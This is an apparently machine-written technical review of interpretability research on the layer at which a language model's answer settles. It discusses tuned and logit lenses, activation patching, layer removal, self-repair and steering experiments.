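When a prompt limits the answer to a few labels, those labels rise to the top ranks well before one of them settles as the answer. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples and then a question, on tasks that included MMLU (answered with a letter) and film reviews (answered "positive" or "negative"). The valid labels usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, but their order kept changing in the second half.

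A model's intermediate layers can favour some answers over others. On MMLU, Pythia's middle layers somewhat favoured "A". On film reviews, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer. An answer of "positive" may therefore settle earlier than one of "negative", even if both reviews are equally easy for the model to classify. Lee and Yoshinaga found the same kind of bias towards "True" when they asked models to judge statements.

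To check the two stages without a lens, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on a film review, saved the hidden state at the position where the answer begins, and copied it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. If the model has not settled on a type of label by that layer, the remaining layers can still use the MMLU question to produce a letter. Patches in the early layers did produce letters. Past a fairly sharp transition, patches in later layers made the model answer the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative" instead.

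This is good evidence that the type of label becomes fixed partway through the network. It is weaker evidence about how the model chooses between the labels, because the researchers recorded only which task the output label belonged to. If the film review was negative, a late patch that produced "positive" would count the same as one that produced "negative".

The test also checks the tuned lens. Gupta and colleagues estimated the transition from the lens as the first layer at which the valid labels filled the top ranks (the top four for MMLU and the top two for film reviews). This estimate agreed well with the patching results in three of the models. In Llama 3 8B it was too late, because near misses such as "neutral" or a lowercase letter occupied one of the top ranks. A strict rule can therefore overstate the depth at which a model narrows down its options.

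Researchers can cancel out a bias towards particular letters by moving the correct option around. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), another patching study of multiple choice, averages accuracy over the positions of the correct answer, so a model that always outputs "A" scores 25%. The same approach would work for settling depth if researchers ran each question four times, with the correct option under a different letter each time, and averaged the four depths.

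### The prompt and the model's training

The settling depth also depends on where the relevant information is in a long prompt. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) gave a model several documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. He used the logit lens to count the layers between the point where the correct answer first became the top prediction and the point where it stayed there. On average, there were more of these layers when the relevant document was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end. The model had to find the answer in the prompt in every case, so the extra layers aren't a sign that it switched from reading to guessing. It was also less accurate when the document was in the middle, so it may have been less confident there.

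Repetitive text may also affect settling depth. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest share of late-settling tokens of the six models. But in one run of 2,048 tokens, it fell into a short loop and used only 45 different tokens. A model derived from it by training on DeepSeek-R1's output used 311. The base model may have settled early partly because its text was easy to predict. Copying doesn't guarantee early settling, however, since GPT-2 settled late on "plasma" even though it was copying the word.

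Findings differ on how much a prompt's subject affects the settling depth. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* found that the share of a model's parameters above its mean settling layer varied by a factor of up to 1.8 between prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. Wei and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge questions and concluded that the task had only a weak effect, though their similarity measures can miss changes in the top-ranked token.

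### Final confidence

Confidence is the hardest of these properties to deal with because it is so closely related to settling. Early-exit methods such as CALM, from Schuster and colleagues, rely on this relationship by stopping once the model is confident enough. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024), raising the confidence required to stop increased next-word accuracy from 31.7% to 35.7% but reduced the speed-up over running every layer from 1.37 to 1.15 times. At the lower threshold, the model more often stopped before it had reached the right word.

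These results are about confidence at the layer where the model stops. Final confidence should also be related to settling depth, because late layers can easily overturn a narrow lead. The image classifier trained to decide by tiny margins may be an example.

Recalled answers are probably more confident than guesses on average, so they could settle earlier even if recall had no separate effect on depth. Suppose we measure 100 recalled answers and 100 guesses in a 32-layer model. Confident answers all settle at layer 16 and unsure ones at layer 24:

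| | Confident, layer 16 | Unsure, layer 24 | Mean depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 80 | 20 | 17.6 |
| Guessed | 20 | 80 | 22.4 |

Recalled answers and guesses settle 4.8 layers apart on average, but this difference comes from confidence. Confident recalled answers settle at the same layer as confident guesses, and unsure recalled answers settle at the same layer as unsure guesses. A study that ignored confidence could easily report the difference as a sign of recall. Depth helps distinguish recalled answers from guesses, since 80% of the answers that settle at layer 16 are recalled. But 80% of confident answers are also recalled, and we can measure confidence from the output without looking inside the network.

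Recall could still matter despite the zero gap. Recalling a fact may make the model confident, and that confidence may make the answer settle early. If so, recall does cause early settling, and comparing answers of equal confidence removes the effect. The matched comparison tests only whether depth adds information about the process once we know the confidence.

### What layers can add to confidence

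Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, compared right and wrong answers in this way. They tested nine models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on five multiple-choice benchmarks. At the answer position, they recorded what each MLP sublayer added to the residual stream and followed the running total through the network. They described this path with eleven geometric features, such as how sharply it turned and how early it pointed towards its endpoint. They then trained a linear probe to predict errors from these features and the probability of the chosen option.

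The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones better than that probability alone in 41 of 45 combinations of model and benchmark. Using only the path features, without the probability, it still did better in 35. The advantage also held within bins of answers with similar confidence. Outside the most confident bin, probability barely separated right answers from wrong ones within a bin, with AUROCs of about 0.5 to 0.6, while the probe did better in nearly all bins.

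Qwen2.5-14B gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.97 in each of two answers, one right and one wrong. The wrong answer's path already pointed towards its endpoint in the early layers, while the right answer's path did not. This is only one pair, but we would expect the reverse if early commitment were a sign of reliable knowledge.

So the path through the layers contains information that the top probability doesn't. Eusebi and colleagues measured the size and direction of MLP updates, not when an answer became readable, so their result is not yet evidence that settling depth contains this information. Huang and colleagues found that, among trivia answers given with very high confidence, the settling depths of right and wrong answers overlapped. Both results could be true if settling depth doesn't capture the part of the path that contains the information.

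The features that identified errors also varied by benchmark. For Qwen2.5-14B, errors in judging summaries tended to involve an early commitment followed by a large late update, while errors in reading comprehension involved sideways drift around the middle of the network. On benchmarks left out of its training data, the probe beat the top probability only some of the time.

A bias toward one option letter could explain part of the probe's success. If a model picks "A" too often, its "A" answers are wrong more often than its others, and the probe may be able to recognize a path through the layers that ends at "A". A baseline that sees only the top probability can't use this bias, because it has no information about which letter the model chose. A probe trained on the probabilities of all four options would be a fairer baseline, because it could learn the same bias without using the intermediate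 layers.

### What a fair comparison has to match

A study that wants to attribute a difference in depth to recall and guessing should keep these things the same in both groups:

- The model, including its stage of training, along with the lens and the settling rule.
- The answer word. Ideally, the model recalls "Ohio" for one person and guesses it for another. If that isn't possible, the words should at least be equally common and belong to the same part of speech.
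- The number of tokens in the answer, and which of them the researchers measure.
- The answer format. In multiple choice, the correct option should appear equally often under each letter.
- The length of the prompt, how repetitive it is, and where it contains the relevant information.
- The source and difficulty of the questions, which contamination studies failed to match when they took leaked and clean items from different benchmarks.
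- The final probability of the answer and its lead over the runner-up.

Matching on confidence can leave few guesses to compare, and those may be unusual. In the invented example, only 20 of the 100 guesses were confident. A model that confidently names a birthplace it never learned is probably following a strong cue, such as the sound of the name, so a comparison limited to confident answers would mostly be between recall and rules of thumb. Researchers should therefore report the difference in depth both with and without matching, and show how many answers of each kind remain after matching.

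## Whether the model uses what the lens reads

Even if a study matches all of these properties, it measures depth with a lens. The lens may show an answer that the model isn't using at that layer, or fail to show information that the model is already using, such as the user's opinion in the sycophancy studies.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probing and patching can disagree in both directions in image transformers that count objects. In these networks, each part of the image has its own position, and a separate summary position collects the count. In the middle layers, probes could barely decode the count from the objects' positions, but patching those positions could change the model's answer. In the final layers, probes decoded the count accurately from the same positions, but patching them had no effect. This is plausibly because attention reads from the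 objects' positions around the middle of the network and has stopped by the end.

The same mismatch can occur in language. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) used questions that require a model to identify a city's state or country. The state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but replacing it with a different one redirected the answer more often at the city's name than at the end.

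An answer that is readable in the middle of written reasoning may be only the next thing the model is about to write, rather than its eventual answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory test on Qwen3.5-4B that replaced the whole hidden state at layer 20. This often changed what the model mentioned next, but the eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

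### Causal tests of the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens, erased each one in turn, and measured how much the predictions of the lens and of the model changed:

influence of v = average over text of KL(prediction ‖ prediction after erasing v)

The first direction v has the largest influence on the lens. The second has the largest influence of any direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

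They erased directions by mean ablation, which sets the hidden state's value along v to its average over many texts. Setting the value to zero instead could be misleading. Suppose the value along some direction is always between 49 and 51. It contains almost no information about the text, but later layers may only work properly if it is near 50. Setting it to zero could then damage the output and make the direction look important, while setting it to 50 would change very little.

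At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. However, the model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

In a second test, on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues checked whether changing the hidden state affects the lens's prediction and the model's output in the same way. They replaced the hidden state's values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text. If this makes "dog" more likely in the lens's prediction, it should also make "dog" more likely in the model's output. The two changes agreed more in late layers than in early ones, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than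 for the logit lens.

This is good evidence that the tuned lens reads features the model uses, at least in later layers. But it doesn't show that the model has finished computing its answer when the reading settles. In the Mars example, the tuned lens showed "red" well before the model had computed it. If the lens inferred "red" from a direction that represents Mars, erasing that direction would make "red" less likely in both the lens's reading and the model's output. The lens would then pass both tests even though it had shown the answer too early.

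The correlation is also an average over ordinary text, so it could be high even if the lens did badly on some kinds of answer, such as guesses about obscure people. A study of settling depth depends on the lens being reliable in those cases.

### Skipping and swapping layers

If a model has finished once its answer settles, the layers after that point should matter little. The simplest test is to remove layers. Belrose and colleagues removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and found that only the first was crucial. Removing any other single layer barely worsened the model's predictions.

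Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, with exceptions at the ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so the exact order of these layers seems to matter little.

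From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

- *Detokenization.* The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- *Feature engineering.* Layers up to about the middle build up features of the text, while the logit lens shows very little progress towards the final prediction.
- *Prediction ensembling.* From about the midpoint, many neurons together convert these features into candidates for the next token.
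- *Residual sharpening.* The last layers adjust the probabilities, partly by suppressing some candidates.

They present this as a hypothesis about the average over many tokens, with fuzzy boundaries. If it is right, a logit lens reading can hardly settle in the first half of the network, even if the model has the information it needs early on. The settling depth would mostly reflect when the model converts that information into a word.

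Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at what late layers contribute. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream:

relative change = size of (original update − update after the skip) / size of original update

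Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though the layers there were just as important for the model's output. So the late layers seem to work largely independently of one another.

Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer for all tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens also began to converge on the final prediction around the network's midpoint. They conclude that the first half integrates information that later tokens can reuse, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token.

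So an answer that settles in the second half may settle after most of the reusable work is done. But "refining" includes raising "Paris" from 60% to 90%, which doesn't change the answer, and it could also include choosing between "Paris" and "Lyon".

### Whether harder problems use more layers

The idea that settling depth measures reasoning, as in the deep-thinking ratio, assumes that harder problems need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

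depth score = sum over layers of (layer number × importance) / sum of importances

In a three-layer model with importances of 5, 3 and 2, the score is (5 + 6 + 6) / 10, or 1.7. If a harder problem raised the last layer's importance from 2 to 5, the score would rise to 2.0.

They computed the score for competition mathematics problems at different difficulty levels and for questions that require different numbers of facts, using 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. They also erased the information at single tokens, layer by layer, in Llama 3.1 8B. In an arithmetic problem, all of the tokens, including those for later steps of the calculation, mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model worked through the steps one after another, the tokens for later steps should have mattered until later layers than those for earlier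 steps.

However, the depth score counts only a layer's effects on future tokens, and late layers have almost none. The score would therefore miss any extra work that late layers do on the current token when a problem is hard, which is the kind of work a late settling depth is supposed to reveal. Twenty examples per level may also be too few to detect a modest trend.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes a follow-up study that used school problems, competition problems and a test of everyday language understanding, and also found no systematic link between difficulty and depth. Both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer. The paper instead used short stories about families, in which the answer is a single word. In the easiest, Michael has a son John, John has a sister Elizabeth, and the model has to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Harder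 stories can take five or more steps. The paper's results partly differ from those of the earlier studies, which is a reason not to treat their failure to find a link as final.

According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, models also need a minimum number of layers to do some multi-step tasks. This doesn't imply that a deep model uses fewer of its layers on an easy question. It could run the same 32-layer procedure on every question, which would be enough for some and not for others.

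How a model was trained may matter too. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems and looked at four examples. In all the models, later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was strongest in a design that uses the same weights at every layer, which makes it easy to reuse in later layers what was learned in an early one. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same data mostly didn't produce the effect. So transformers can use extra layers for extra steps, but models trained on ordinary text may not learn to.

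Larger models also don't seem to use their extra layers for new kinds of steps. Csordás and colleagues used linear maps to try to predict the hidden states of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. This somewhat supports comparing models by relative depth, at least within one family.

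### Likelihood and generation

The apparent importance of late layers also depends on how researchers score the model. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU in several ways. When they compared only the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, just the first few layers mattered. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops in score.

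They found a similar contrast across tasks:

| Task | Model | Scoring | Largest drop in accuracy | Where removal hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | About 30 points | Early layers |
| Looking up a value in a list | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | About 80 points | First few layers |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | About 6 points | Early and middle layers |
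| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | Written solution | 60 points or more | Early and middle layers |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Written solution | Over 50 points | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 |

Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers. But the tasks that showed this also required the model to write many tokens, and that alone could explain much of the result. Suppose removing a late layer changes the model's choice of token 1% of the time. This would hardly matter on a multiple-choice question scored by a single comparison, but in a solution of 200 tokens, the chance that every token stays the same is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Many changes would be harmless, but one wrong digit can make a solution incorrect.

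MathQA also requires mathematical reasoning, but the late layers mattered little when the model only had to rank its answer options. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the cleanest test would be to score the same mathematics problems both ways. The results also differ between models. In Qwen3-8B, removing any one of certain attention heads in layer 35, close to the output, lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points. In Llama, removing heads did the most damage in the early and middle layers.

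Settling depth describes a single token, so it is closer to the probability tests than to written solutions. So a study that finds late layers essential for writing out a proof doesn't show that any particular token in the proof settled late because it was hard.

### Self-repair

Removal experiments can also understate a layer's role, because later layers may compensate, much as backup heads do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, using the same 1,209 factual prompts that PRISM's creators re-examined. They measured each layer's importance both by how much its output adds directly to the top token's logit and by how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

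For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer's output lowered the leading token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. We would expect the drop to be at least as large as that contribution, since the replacement removes it and may also disrupt later layers. But later layers compensated. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late MLPs, which normally push the leading token's logit down, pushed it down less when an earlier layer had stopped supporting that token. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

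The late MLPs' normal behaviour resembles the final-layer suppression that Lv and colleagues observed. It is another way a model can keep adjusting an answer after its rank has settled.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the final logit − change in the head's direct contribution

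If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of this repair to the normalization step before the unembedding, rather than to later layers taking over. That step divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the hidden state smaller, so normalization amplifies everything that remains. If the divisor shrinks by 2% and the correct token's logit is 15, this alone adds about 0.3 to the logit, which would be enough to explain all of the repair in the example above.

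Because of self-repair, a small effect from removing a layer is weak evidence that the layer does little in normal use. The robustness that Lad and colleagues found in the middle layers may be partly due to self-repair. When Halawi and colleagues removed late attention heads from GPT-J, other heads may likewise have taken over some of the copying of false labels. A large effect is more informative, as long as the intervention doesn't put the network into a state it never normally reaches.

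### Changing an answer after it becomes readable

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) changed the answer in the hidden state, rather than removing layers, and checked whether the output changed to match. He asked four models 2,256 factual questions, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" The questions had only 62 possible answers, and many questions shared each one. For each answer and layer, he averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt over all the questions to which the model had given that answer, right or wrong, and called this average the answer's centroid.

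To measure how readable an answer was, he took questions about other people and places and counted how often the hidden state lay closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give. In each model, this share jumped at a single layer, which he calls the onset. He then took questions that the model had answered wrongly and moved the hidden state towards the right answer:

new state = old state + centroid of right answer − centroid of given answer

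| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 28 | 42 | 16 |
| Onset layer | 15 | 20 | 26 | 10 |
| Answer readable, one layer before | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Answer readable, at the onset | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Wrong answers corrected by a move before the onset | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Wrong answers corrected by a move at 90% of the depth | 97% | 94% | 97% | 83% |

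Random moves of the same size at 90% of the depth produced the right answer in only 2 to 4% of cases. So an answer can be readable for a third of the network or more and still be easy to change. Once an answer has settled, the model will keep it if nothing intervenes, but the later layers will still switch to a different answer if one appears in the hidden state.

As Rana acknowledges, the late moves are weaker evidence than their success rates suggest. They were almost half as long as the hidden state and were made close to the output, so they may just have written the new answer there. Smaller moves, about 5 to 8% of the hidden state's length, are better evidence. They corrected 4 to 16% of wrong answers at the first depth he tested at or after the onset, and 0 to 1% at the last depth he tested before it.

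The model also doesn't seem to use the information that can be read from the layers before the onset. One layer earlier, the centroids identified about a third of the answers, compared with 6 to 8% when Rana shuffled the answers between questions. Yet moving the state towards another centroid there did nothing useful. In Llama 3.2 1B, even early moves as large as 44% of the hidden state's length corrected at most 4% of wrong answers. Rana suggests that the answer reaches the end of the prompt only at the onset and overwrites whatever was there. He didn't test this, but it fits the account in which attention in the middle and upper layers fetches a fact from the subject's name.

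The centroids can also detect answers that aren't output-ready. Rana removed the part of the hidden states that lay along the unembedding vectors of the 62 answers' names. In Llama 3.1 8B, the centroids still identified 94% of the answers at 90% of the depth, the same as before the removal. In the sycophancy studies, the logit lens first showed an answer at layer 17 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 28 in Gemma 2 9B, each two layers after Rana's onset. The lens may detect answers late, but those studies used multiple-choice questions, so the gap could also come from the model converting its answer into a letter.

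The onset may be less sharp for other kinds of answers. Readability jumped by 41 to 52 points for countries, cities and languages, but by only 7 to 19 for sports. Rana's questions also had short answers from a fixed list, so the results may not carry over to open-ended answers or long reasoning.

He also looked for signs that a model almost knew the right answer. Each of the three larger models picked the right option in multiple choice for more than half of the questions it had answered wrongly in its own words. The right answer's centroid was typically the closest or second closest at the onset for these near misses, and fourth to eighth for other wrong answers. This ranking separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.66 for the model's confidence in its reply. But ranking the candidates by their final output probabilities did about as well, at 0.77 to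 0.82, and doesn't require looking at the earlier layers.
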